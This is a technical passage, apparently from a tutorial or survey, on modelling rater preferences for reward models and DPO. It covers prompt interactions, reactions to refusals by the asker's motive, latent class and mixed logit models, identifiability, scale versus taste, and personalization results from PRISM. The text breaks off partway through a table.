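In preference data, attributes can interact with the prompt as well as with each other. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so its own effect cancels out, but it can still change how much raters value an attribute. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) defines such interactions between an attribute and the context of a choice, and warns against treating the context as a randomized attribute when nobody randomized it. The warning applies to most preference data, since raters usually write their own prompts, and people who ask long questions may differ from people who ask short ones.

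In PRISM, some text features clearly interact with the prompt. Participants held three types of conversation: unguided, about their values, and about a controversial topic. Chen and colleagues estimated how the weights on text features changed with the conversation. The weight on response length, which averaged 5.56 rating points, rose by 1.38 for each standard deviation of extra prompt length. It was also 1.68 points higher on controversial topics than in unguided conversations, while the weight on relevance to the prompt was 1.43 points lower and the penalty for refusals and disclaimers was 1.18 points smaller. The weight on lists and headings did not clearly change. A greater spread of ratings on controversial topics can't explain these differences, because it would have increased the size of every weight.

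Conversation type and prompt length are crude descriptions of a request, so they probably capture only part of this variation. When Chen and colleagues let the weight on length vary freely between one person's conversations, its average was 0.23 and its standard deviation was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, a typical rater would prefer the shorter answer, other things equal, in about one conversation in eleven.

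Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, found a similar pattern in PRISM for the quality of argument. They used a Google classifier to estimate the probability that each response showed reasoning and the probability that it showed nuance. Because the two probabilities were highly correlated, the researchers used their product. Raising the product from 0 to 1 multiplied a response's odds of getting the top rating by 2.2 in unguided conversations, 3.7 in conversations about values, and 4.3 on controversial topics. (The paper reports these as increases of 11.5, 26.8 and 32.8 percent per step of 0.1, each a tenth of the full increase.) Using the product makes it impossible to tell whether people want reasoning, nuance or only the two together.

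Some of the longer answers on controversial topics presumably contain more of this reasoning, so the results for length and argument may partly reflect the same preference. Toxic language also raised the odds of a top rating on controversial topics, but had no clear effect on other topics. Perhaps the classifier gives high toxicity scores to frank discussion of sensitive subjects. Raters who wrote toxic prompts also gave toxic responses higher ratings than other raters did.

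### Refusals and motives

A refusal might be welcome or annoying depending on why someone is asking. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 participants questions to put to a chatbot and a motive for each one. For instance, a participant might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or jokes to offend a particular group. The chatbot complied fully or refused in one of four ways: flatly, with an explanation, by redirecting to a safer topic, or through partial compliance, a vague answer that never openly refuses. Participants rated each reply on 7-point scales.

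In this experiment, the group is aliased with the interaction between motive and refusal. In one group of participants, the chatbot complied when the motive was harmless and refused when it was malicious. In the other group it did the reverse. The motive and whether the chatbot refused therefore determine the group, just as correctness and confidence determined the list in the half-fraction. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless fitted a regression with terms for the group, the motive, the type of reply, and the interactions between motive and reply. Most of the published interactions suggest that refusals are received worse when the motive is malicious, but infinitely many other sets of coefficients fit equally well, including some in which those interactions have the opposite signs.

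The predicted rating for each combination of motive and reply is the same under every such set. Adding up the published coefficients gives the drop in rating compared with full compliance for the same motive:

| Reply | Helpfulness, harmless motive | Helpfulness, malicious motive | Ethical appropriateness, harmless motive | Ethical appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −4.1 | −3.3 | −3.1 | −1.7 |
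| Refusal with explanation | −3.5 | −2.7 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| Redirection | −3.1 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Partial compliance | −1.6 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

On this reading, refusals lowered ratings less when the motive was malicious, and the difference was largest in ratings of how appropriate a flat refusal was. The motive made little difference to ratings of partial compliance. Even with a malicious motive, though, participants rated full compliance highest. They were playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how seriously they took it.

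The motive affected reward models' scores much more strongly. Zheng and colleagues stated the motive in the prompt and had five reward models and GPT-4o score all five types of reply. For questions that looked innocent by themselves, most of the models gave higher scores to full or partial compliance when the motive was harmless, and to a flat or explained refusal when it was malicious. A reward model with the same weights for every prompt could not reverse its ranking like this, but one whose weights depend on the prompt, such as ArmoRM, could. For openly harmful requests, the models' rankings differed, and two models ranked full compliance first regardless of the motive. Partial compliance, the refusal that people liked best, often ranked last among the refusals.

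### Errors that raters miss

Raters' choices may not reveal an interaction that exists in their preferences. According to a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. In the confidence example, raters may therefore miss confident errors that they would mark down if they noticed them.

Suppose raters spot every hedged error but only a share q of the confident ones, and treat the rest as right, confident answers with a utility of 1.6. The average utility of a confident wrong answer is then −0.6q + 1.6(1 − q), or 1.6 − 2.2q. If raters miss more than about 27 percent of confident errors, this average is above zero, and confident errors score higher than hedged ones. If they miss about 55 percent, the average is 0.6. Confidence then seems to add 0.6 to right and wrong answers alike, so the interaction no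 longer appears in the data. Having raters check the facts would reveal it, but collecting more comparisons or training a larger reward model wouldn't.

### How much do interactions improve predictions?

Comparing an additive model with a flexible one might show how much interactions matter in total. Movva and colleagues report figures that seem suitable for this comparison. Across their datasets, a logistic regression on the sparse features had an average AUC of 0.672, while a fine-tuned reward model averaged 0.766. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

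At most part of the 0.094 gap comes from interactions. The sparse features summarize a text embedding and achieve 84 percent of its improvement over guessing. That puts the embedding at an AUC of about 0.70, so roughly a third of the gap comes from information the summary lost. The reward model also uses the full text of the prompt and responses, and can pick up attributes that the embedding represents poorly. Interactions may account for some of the remaining gap, but these numbers can't show how much.

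Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, built explicit interactions into a reward model. To the model's representation of the text, they added four features (length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt) and terms that multiply these features by the representation. On HH-RLHF, the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that interactions influence preference learning, because the comparison doesn't separate the multiplied terms from the features themselves. The features also evidently overlap, since the gains from adding them one at a time (0.03, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.05) sum to 0.16, more than the 0.10 gained from adding them together.

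Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving two models of PRISM ratings the same inputs, which described the responses and the language models that wrote them. One model was a linear logistic regression on pairs of responses, and the other used boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees and can learn both curves and interactions. The trees were 0.76 percentage points more accurate at predicting the preferred response (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 1.10). Part of this gain may come from curved part-worths, for instance if extra length matters less in answers that are already long. But the inputs left out the prompt's length and topic, so the trees couldn't use the interactions with the prompt that Chen and colleagues had found.

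A gap of less than one point in accuracy can hide a reversed preference, as the confidence example shows. When 80 percent of answers are right, a model with the raters' true utilities correctly predicts 73.2 percent of choices between different kinds of answer. An additive model that always favors confidence predicts 72.3 percent. The additive model gets the preference backwards whenever a confident error is compared with a hedged one, but it loses only 0.9 points because those are just 3 percent of the comparisons.

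## How can groups of raters with different tastes be told apart?

An attribute's effect can depend on the rater as well as on the other attributes, and averaging across raters can hide this, as in the Coke and Pepsi example. Researchers can estimate separate part-worths for groups they already know about, such as age groups, but tastes may not follow any characteristic that a survey records. Latent class models instead infer the groups from the raters' choices. This usually requires a record of which choices came from the same rater, which some preference datasets lack.

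### The latent class model

*A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure* (Kamakura and Russell, 1989) divides a market into segments that differ in brand preference and price sensitivity. Kamakura and Russell used the model to study competition between national and store brands in one product category.

The model assumes that there are K classes of people. Class k makes up a share π(k) of the population and has its own part-worths, b(k). If rater n belongs to class k, the probability of all of that rater's choices is the product

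L(n, k) = σ(b(k) · d(n, 1)) × σ(b(k) · d(n, 2)) × …,

where d(n, t) is again the winner's row of attributes minus the loser's row, now for rater n's choice number t. The analyst doesn't know the class, so the probability of the rater's choices is an average over classes:

L(n) = π(1)·L(n, 1) + … + π(K)·L(n, K)

The log-likelihood is the sum of log L(n) over all raters. The formula multiplies the probabilities of a rater's choices before averaging over the classes, because a rater stays in the same class throughout. Averaging first would treat every choice as if a new person had made it.

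The shares can also depend on who the person is. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (Sfeir, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses a second logit to predict a person's class from characteristics of the person and the situation. It applies this model to repeated route choices in a driving simulator and finds three classes, which differ in how drivers learn from their trips as well as in their tastes. Drivers in one class keep trying out routes, while those in another stick to whatever has worked best.

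### One round of the EM algorithm

Estimating the part-worths would take one ordinary logit per class if the analyst knew each rater's class, and Bayes' rule would give each rater's probable class if the analyst knew the part-worths. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between these two easy problems.

Suppose raters choose between a list and plain prose, and the current guess is that they form two equally large classes, which choose the list with probability 0.8 and 0.3. One rater picks the list in three of four choices. A member of the first class would do this, in a given order, with probability 0.8³ × 0.2, or 0.102, and a member of the second class with probability 0.3³ × 0.7, or 0.019. The rater therefore belongs to the first class with probability 0.102/(0.102 + 0.019), or 0.84. After a single choice of the list, that probability would have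 been only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73.

The algorithm does this for every rater. With five raters who made four choices each, the results might be:

| Times the rater chose the list | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.01 |

In the other step, the algorithm re-estimates each class's share and list probability, counting each rater partly in one class and partly in the other. The rater who picked three lists counts as 84 percent of a person in the first class and 16 percent in the second. The probabilities in the table add up to 2.26 people, so the first class's share is now 2.26/5, or 45 percent. Counted this way, its members made 9.03 choices and picked the list in 7.25 of them, so its list probability stays at 0.80. The second class's list probability falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The log-likelihood rises from −12.75 to −12.65,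 and the algorithm repeats both steps until the log-likelihood stops rising.

With several attributes, the re-estimation step fits a logistic regression for each class, weighting each rater's choices by the probability that the rater belongs to that class. A round never lowers the likelihood, but unlike an ordinary logit's, a latent class model's likelihood can have several peaks, and the algorithm may stop at a low one, so analysts run it from many random starting points. The starting classes must differ, because every rater would fit identical classes equally well and the classes would never separate.

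Some developers have applied the method to language models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO, associated with Chidambaram and colleagues, that use EM-style steps to infer raters' types while training a separate language model for each type.

### How many classes?

Adding a class never worsens the best possible fit, so the likelihood alone would favor as many classes as there are raters. Analysts usually fit the model with one class, then two, then three, and compare a score that penalizes extra parameters. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion,

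BIC = −2 log L + p · log N,

where p is the number of parameters and N the sample size. The model with the lowest BIC wins. With three part-worths, each extra class adds four parameters, because it also needs a share. For 500 raters the log-likelihood then has to rise by at least 12.4 to justify another class. If N counts choices rather than raters, and each rater made ten, it has to rise by 17. Analysts also check whether the extra class improves predictions for people whose choices they held back, and whether it is large enough and distinct enough to be of any use.

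A model with three classes can score well even if people don't fall into three types. If tastes vary smoothly from one person to the next, a few classes can approximate the variation, but the boundaries between them may be as arbitrary as those between income brackets. A larger sample will then tend to support more classes.

### Tastes that vary continuously

The mixed logit replaces the classes with a continuous distribution of part-worths, f(b), usually a normal one. The probability of a rater's choices becomes

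L(n) = ∫ σ(b · d(n, 1)) × σ(b · d(n, 2)) × … f(b) db.

This integral generally has no simple formula, so software approximates it by drawing many sets of part-worths from f, calculating the probability of the rater's choices under each, and averaging the results. The analyst then searches for the mean and spread of f that make all the raters' choices most probable. If everyone is sure to dislike an attribute, such as a higher price, a lognormal distribution can keep its part-worth from changing sign between raters.

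Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that mixed logit models can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, as Liu and Zhang (2026) note in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*. The proof allows f, the distribution of tastes, to take whatever shape is needed, but in practice analysts choose the shape in advance.

The two classes in the example have list probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, which correspond to part-worths of 1.39 and −0.85, with a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 1.12. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would place a third of the raters between −0.5 and 0.5, where they hardly care about lists, but nobody in the population is like that. Sfeir and colleagues make this argument for using classes when people differ in kind, since a distribution with a single peak isn't designed to represent separate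 groups. Classes are the cruder approximation when people differ only in degree.

### Hierarchical Bayes

A mixed logit describes the population, but companies often want part-worths for each person, as would a developer who wanted to personalize a chatbot. Respondents in a conjoint study typically answer ten to twenty questions, according to Liu and Zhang, which is too few to estimate a person's part-worths from their answers alone. Hierarchical Bayes also uses the other respondents' answers. It treats each person's part-worths as a draw from the population distribution and estimates the part-worths and the distribution together. A common method draws plausible part-worths for each person given the population distribution, then draws a plausible distribution given those part-worths, and repeats this thousands of times.

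For a single part-worth, the result is roughly

estimate = (1 − B) × (person's own estimate) + B × (population mean), with B = v/(v + V).

Here v is the squared standard error of the person's own estimate, and V is the variance of the part-worth across people. The formula is exact for ratings with normally distributed noise and approximate for choices.

For the rater who chose the list three times out of four, those choices alone imply a part-worth of log 3, or 1.10, with a squared standard error of 1.33. If the population has a mean of 0.27 and a variance of 1.25, B is 0.52 and the estimate shrinks to 0.67, so the rater's predicted chance of choosing a list is 66 percent instead of 75 percent. If the rater had chosen the list 30 times out of 40, B would be only 0.10 and the estimate would be 1.02. Shrinkage also helps with the raters who chose the list every time, because their choices alone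 would give infinite estimates.

The latent class model does something similar, predicting that the first rater will choose a list with probability 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.3, or 72 percent. Liu and Zhang describe both methods as shrinkage toward what the population has in common, and cite work showing that hierarchical Bayes is equivalent to a regression that penalizes distance from the population mean. A developer could do the same in a reward model by giving each rater separate weights and penalizing departures from the average.

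Shrinkage makes estimates less accurate for people with unusual tastes, because it treats them as more average the fewer choices they have made. In Liu and Zhang's comparison on yogurt purchase records, TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial data tables, predicted held-out purchases better than hierarchical Bayes and ran 16 times faster. Its advantage was largest for consumers with 10 to 40 purchases, where Liu and Zhang say shrinkage most distorts the estimates for atypical consumers. Most of the gain came from giving the network information about which purchases belonged to the same consumer. But TabPFN only predicts choices, so an analyst can't get part-worths from it.

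### Why does it matter who made each choice?

Suppose a dataset contains one choice per rater. The two equal classes together then choose the list in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55 percent, of all comparisons. A population in which every rater chooses the list with probability 0.55 would produce the same share, so even a million more such comparisons could not distinguish the two populations.

Groups with different tastes can be detected from two choices per rater. Suppose half the raters choose the list with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.3. The share who choose it both times is then (0.8² + 0.3²)/2, or 0.365. If every rater instead chose it with probability 0.55, that share would be 0.55², or about 0.303. The share is higher with two groups because raters who chose the list once are more likely than the others to choose it again, which would not happen if everyone had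 the same tastes.

Two choices per rater are still not enough to identify the classes. A population in which 80 percent of raters choose the list with probability 0.675, and the other 20 percent with probability 0.05, also produces 55 percent lists overall, and 36.5 percent of its raters also choose the list both times. We need a third choice to tell the two populations apart, because 27.0 percent of raters choose the list all three times in the first population and 24.6 percent do in the second. When all choices concern the same contrast, identifying K classes requires at least 2K − 1 choices per rater. The prompts can differ, as long as a rater's taste for lists carries over from one prompt to the next.

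In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) derive a simple test for the case in which raters see the same pair twice. They code the two choices as +1 and −1 and define persistent disagreement as the variance, across raters, of each rater's average choice. Half of that variance equals the chance that two different raters disagree minus the chance that one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. With the two original classes, different raters disagree 49.5 percent of the time and a rater contradicts an earlier choice 37 percent of the time. The 12.5-point difference is due to taste. In the uniform population, both figures are 49.5 percent.

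The test assumes that a rater judges the pair afresh the second time. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more consistent, and the test will count some of the noise as taste.

### Can anonymous pairs ever be enough?

A model is identified if perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities would leave only one possible set of parameters. Published results seem to contradict each other on whether pairwise comparisons are enough to identify a model of raters with different tastes. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Chidambaram and colleagues argue that pairwise comparisons can be insufficient when raters belong to unobserved groups, and that richer feedback, such as ternary feedback, is needed. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that pairs cannot identify the distribution of preferences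 and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Yet *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous pairs can identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models.

Pairwise choices can fail to distinguish groups with opposite tastes from raters with no preferences. Suppose half of the raters assign utilities of 2, 0 and −2 to responses A, B and C, and the other half assign −2, 0 and 2. Each response then wins half of the time in every pair, just as it would if all raters were indifferent. But if raters choose the best of all three responses, the two groups pick B only 12 percent of the time, because it is nobody's favorite, while indifferent raters pick it 33 percent of the time. Three-way choices therefore distinguish the two cases even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once.

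The theorem on two-class mixtures allows for such exceptions because it establishes only *generic* identifiability, which means that the parameters for which identification fails have measure zero and would never come up in a random draw. Two groups of exactly equal size with exactly opposite tastes are one such exception. The theorem also requires at least five responses, because with fewer there are more unknowns than win rates. Two classes with n responses have 2(n − 1) utilities and one share to estimate, from the win rates of n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four responses give six win rates for seven unknowns, and five give ten for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so the proof uses algebraic geometry. If raters choose among three responses at a time, or rank all of them, four responses are enough.

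The result covers only two classes. If the number of classes is unlimited, opposite groups are no longer a coincidence, because replacing some indifferent raters in almost any varied population with two small groups of opposite tastes leaves every pairwise win rate unchanged. Many distributions of taste then fit the same data. Pairs are insufficient in that sense, so both claims can be true.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) prove in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* that the distribution of part-worths in a multinomial logit can be recovered without assuming its shape, even if the attributes vary only over a small range. With pairs, opposite groups remain a problem unless the analyst can rule them out. For example, if every rater prefers correct answers to wrong ones, no two groups can be exact opposites, and pairs would be sufficient given enough variation in the attributes.

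When the evidence comes from the shape of the response curve, attributes have to vary. Suppose that doubling the number of lists doubles their effect on utility. In the two-class population, the rate of choosing the response with more lists then rises from 80 to 94 percent in the first class and falls from 30 to 16 percent in the second. These changes cancel, so the overall win rate stays at 55 percent. In the uniform population, it rises to 60 percent. This inference assumes that each rater's choices follow a logistic curve. Without that assumption, a 55 percent win rate could also mean that everyone has the same tastes and a flatter curve.

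Identification also doesn't establish how much data one needs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set that question aside, and Fang and colleagues call mixtures of Bradley–Terry models "notoriously difficult to analyze". Escanciano (2020), in *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity*, shows that cumulative shares and quantiles of the part-worths in a mixed logit have an infinite efficiency bound. This means that, without an assumption about the distribution's shape, no estimate of the share of raters who dislike lists can improve at the usual rate, at which four times as much data halves the error. If a mixed logit gives a precise figure for that share, much of the precision therefore comes from the assumed bell curve.

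Reward model data are further from these ideal conditions. Most prompts have only a few responses, and few raters see the same pair, so an analyst has to assume that tastes for attributes carry over between prompts. The task is much easier if the analyst knows which rater made each choice, and can therefore see when the same rater prefers lists on several prompts.

### Do raters differ in taste or in consistency?

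Suppose one rater has part-worths of 2 for correctness and 1 for conciseness, and another has part-worths of 1 and 0.5. Both value correctness twice as much as conciseness, so they have the same tastes. But the first picks a correct answer over an otherwise equal wrong one 88 percent of the time, and the second only 73 percent. They differ in scale, which is how consistently people choose. A latent class model may put them in different classes, although the same chatbot would suit both.

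Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned marketing researchers that the scale of utility in a logit model is inversely related to the variance of the noise. Comparing raw part-worths between two groups can therefore suggest a difference in taste when one group was only less attentive. They proposed a two-stage test. The analyst first fits the two groups separately, then fits them together with the same part-worths, except for a single multiplier on all of one group's part-worths. If the joint model fits about as well, the groups share the same tastes, and the analyst can then test whether the multiplier is one. The raters above would pass the first stage with a multiplier of one half, but groups with part-worths of (2, 1) and (1, 2) would not, because no multiplier turns one set into the other.

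The test compares groups that the analyst has defined in advance. Whether one can separate scale from taste for individuals is more disputed. Louviere and others have argued that much of what mixed logits report as variation in taste is variation in scale, with some people simply choosing more randomly than others. Fiebig and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model that allows for both. In one version, a person's part-worths are

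scale × (average part-worths + personal deviations).

If the model leaves out individual deviations in taste, people differ only in how consistently they choose. If it keeps those deviations but gives everyone the same scale, it is an ordinary mixed logit. Fiebig and colleagues compared the full model with these two versions on ten datasets, and the results favored allowing scale to differ between people. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* made a similar comparison and found little value in modeling differences in scale without also modeling differences in taste.

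Critics object that a better fit can't separate scale from taste, because choices reveal only their product. An ordinary mixed logit can also represent people who differ in scale if it lets part-worths rise and fall together. The critics attribute the generalized model's better fit to its more flexible distribution, which allows more people at the extremes. Their objection seems logically right, but it doesn't affect the ratios between a person's part-worths.

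### Random sensitivity in AI training

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring the mixed logit to language models. In ordinary DPO, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is σ(β·Δr), where Δr is the difference in reward implied by the language model and β is a fixed number that acts as the scale. MixDPO draws β from a lognormal or gamma distribution, learns that distribution during training, and minimizes the average of

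loss = −log E[σ(β·Δr)],

where E is the average over possible values of β.

Conjoint analysts would call MixDPO a model of scale rather than taste. Because its β is always positive, every rater prefers the same response, and only the strength of that preference varies. Imai, Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, and leave out disagreement over what quality is. MixDPO therefore cannot represent one group that likes lists and another that dislikes them.

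The loss also averages over β separately for each comparison, so it doesn't use information about which rater made which choice. It can detect variation in β only from the shape of the curve relating reward gap to win rate. If β is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, a reward gap of 4 gives a win rate of 94 percent, compared with 98 percent when β is always 1. At a gap of 1, the two win rates are almost the same. A wide distribution of β therefore fits data in which the apparently better response loses surprisingly often. Raters with different sensitivities, careless raters, or a group with different tastes could all produce such data.

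In the experiments, GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training:

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
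| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The figures are win rates in percent. The lognormal version did at least as well as DPO in every comparison, while the gamma version fell 11 and 17 points below DPO on HH-RLHF. The learned variance of β fell quickly on HH-RLHF and more slowly on the other two datasets. Imai, Heydari and colleagues interpret this variance as a measure of how much preferences vary. It is plausible that they vary more in PRISM and Community Alignment, which were designed to collect diverse opinions, but we can't tell from the variance what kind of variation it reflects. Some of the gains may also come from a better average β, since ordinary DPO used a single β of 0.1.

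### Evidence of preference strength

Scale can differ between prompts as well as between raters. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) divides the reward gap by a number q that represents the noise for a given prompt. Choices alone can't determine q, just as they can't determine the unit of utility.

Ratings of preference strength can help if the analyst knows what reward gap each rating stands for. In Khorasani and colleagues' model, the score for a comparison is (reward gap − margin)/q, where the margin is larger for stronger preferences. Suppose "slightly better" has a margin of 1 and "much better" a margin of 3. If A is slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and A much better than C, adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves 1/q. If "much better" had a margin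 of 2, the margins would cancel too, and q could take any value. They prove that, in general, q is identified only if the margins can't be written as differences between fixed values for the responses.

A single comparison never meets this condition, and most prompts in their training data have only one pair of responses. They therefore train one network to predict q from features of the prompt, and caution that its output may reflect model error as well as uncertainty among raters. The theorem also assumes the scores are known, but real data contain only choices and ratings.

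In their experiments with language models, Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement between raters as a substitute for ratings of preference strength. This works if raters share the same tastes, because a wide gap in utility then produces near-unanimous choices. If their tastes differ, an even split may mean that two groups have strong but opposite preferences.

### Ties hidden by forced choices

An even split can also mean that raters see no difference between the responses. Many comparisons don't let raters report a tie, and developers often discard close pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) that the developers of Llama 3 removed pairs with similar responses before DPO training.

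Statisticians have had models for ties since the 1960s. In Rao and Kupper's model, a person declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α, so A wins with probability σ(gap − α), B wins with probability σ(−gap − α), and the rest are ties. If equally good responses tie half the time, α is log 3, or about 1.1. If A's utility is higher by 1, A wins 48 percent of the time, B wins 11 percent, and 42 percent are ties. If raters have to choose and flip a coin when they would otherwise declare a tie, A wins 68 percent of the time. An ordinary logit fitted to these choices would estimate the gap as 0.77 instead of 1, so hidden ties lower the estimated scale.

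Chen, Yang and colleagues built this model and a similar one by Davidson into DPO and tested them on translation and summarization. Adding close pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO perform worse, while the versions that treated those pairs as ties avoided this decline and stayed closer to the starting model. An automatic quality score or a trained model identified the close pairs, so the experiments didn't measure how often people would have declared a tie.

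Saravanan and colleagues combine ties with repeated choices. Three populations could each produce an even split on the same pair of responses:

| Population | Two raters disagree | A rater contradicts an earlier choice | Raters choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference that changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal groups with fixed, opposite preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
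| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices can't tell these populations apart, because they supply only the first column of figures, which is the same in every row. Repeated choices identify the opposed groups, and a "no preference" option identifies the indifferent raters. The distinction matters because a developer might average out the noise in one population, personalize the chatbot for another, and ask the third for more information. In simulations with 512 anonymous choices per pair, a rule that used only those choices picked the right action about as often as guessing. The rule was reliable in all three cases only when it also used both repeated choices and the option to abstain.

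## How much do raters differ in practice?

Community Alignment and PRISM both record which rater made each choice, so researchers can use them to measure how much tastes vary. Raters in both datasets differ, but using raters' identities has so far improved predictions only a little.

### Paragraphs or lists?

Movva and colleagues estimated how much weight each Community Alignment rater gives each feature of a response, and then how much these weights vary between raters after allowing for sampling error. The table shows the five features whose weights vary most and, in the last row, one of those whose weights vary least. Weights are in log-odds per standard deviation of the feature.

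| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation across raters |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Plain prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Practical suggestions, without ethical or philosophical reframing | +0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 |
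| Emphasis on outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Raters disagreed most about formatting, although the responses in this dataset were meant to differ in values. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Their model assumes that weights follow a bell curve, and a curve with the estimated mean and standard deviation puts about 19 percent of raters above zero, so the 18 percent estimate probably depends on the assumed shape. The preference for paragraphs varied with age, education and gender, while the weight on sustainability varied with country and political views.

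Some of the variation may come from differences in scale. Raters who choose more consistently have larger weights on every feature, so the features with strong average effects should also vary most, as they do in the table. But if raters differed only in scale, the ratio of standard deviation to average would be the same for every feature. It is 0.56 for practical suggestions and 1.14 for paragraphs. Scale can account for a standard deviation of at most about 0.21 (0.56 × 0.37) in the weight on paragraphs, which is half the actual figure. The rest presumably comes from differences in taste.

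Movva and colleagues then tested whether a personal weight improves predictions. They fitted a pooled model to the less active raters. For each more active rater, they adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, shrinking it toward the pooled value as hierarchical Bayes would. With 16 conversations per rater, this raised the AUC on the same rater's other conversations by up to 1.1 percent, and the gain was still growing as they added conversations. When they had only a few conversations per rater, they gained more by choosing those where the responses differed most in formatting. They personalized formatting but not political features because they worried about creating echo chambers.

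### Why stable differences are hard to use

PRISM has much shorter histories, with a median of six conversations per rater, but Chen and colleagues still found stable differences in how much raters rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23 standard deviations of a rater's scores, and the weights had a standard deviation of 0.17 across raters. The standard deviation across raters was 0.12 for refusals, 0.10 for coherence, 0.09 for the density of numbers and names, and 0.08 for lists and headings. Lists may have mattered less here than in Community Alignment because PRISM limited the length of responses, which had a median of 57 words.

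Yet Chen and colleagues could hardly tell which raters had the high weights. They randomly split each rater's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights from each half. The correlation between the two sets of estimates, averaged over the twelve features, was only 0.02.

A low correlation is what one should expect from so little data. When two noisy measurements are taken of the same quantity, their correlation is

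V / (V + v),

where V is the variance of the true weights across raters and v is the variance of the error in each measurement. Chen and colleagues simulated ratings from people whose weights differed as much as their model had estimated, and the correlation for length came out at 0.044. With V = 0.17², or 0.029, that implies a v of about 0.63 and a standard error of about 0.79. A rater whose true weight is 0.40 could easily get an estimate of −0.4 or 1.2.

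The error in any one rater's estimate is large, but it matters less for the population. With 1,396 raters, we can tell that the estimates vary slightly more than they would from noise alone, even without knowing which raters have high true weights. Raising the correlation between the halves to 0.5 would require about 22 times as much data, or roughly 65 conversations in each half.

The evidence for stable differences between raters isn't conclusive, because a method with fewer assumptions gave a confidence interval for the variance of the length weight that included zero. But when Chen and colleagues simulated ratings without stable differences, their main test statistic never rose above 8, compared with 103 for length in the real data. The result also held after they allowed for the possibility that some raters habitually write longer prompts, which are associated with a stronger preference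 for length.

Choice modelers have long had the same difficulty. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, call it the incidental parameters problem and address it by predicting a person's part-worths from age, income and similar characteristics. In PRISM, however, adding demographics and raters' experience of AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points.

Other personal information did little better. A pooled linear model ranked 65.8 percent of held-out pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points with personal information, using either a rater's written feedback on other conversations or the rater's preference for particular language models. Weights estimated from the rater's own scores lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, although they slightly improved predictions of the scores themselves. Replacing the linear model with boosted trees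 trained on pairs raised accuracy by 1.11 points without any personal information.

### The same raters two years later

These results concern predictions, but a developer also needs to know whether people prefer a chatbot trained on their own choices. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the PRISM raters back after two years. The 530 who took part came from 52 countries, and each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which.

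One chatbot was Llama 3.1 8B as released by Meta. Another was the same model after DPO training on the pooled preferences of all PRISM raters. Training the personalized version also involved learning ten vectors for each rater, which are placed before the prompt in the model's input. Each rater's vectors were a weighted mix of components shared by all raters, so the model could also learn from other people's choices. The last chatbot had no PRISM training but was given a written description of the rater.

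| Chatbot | Chosen after the first response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
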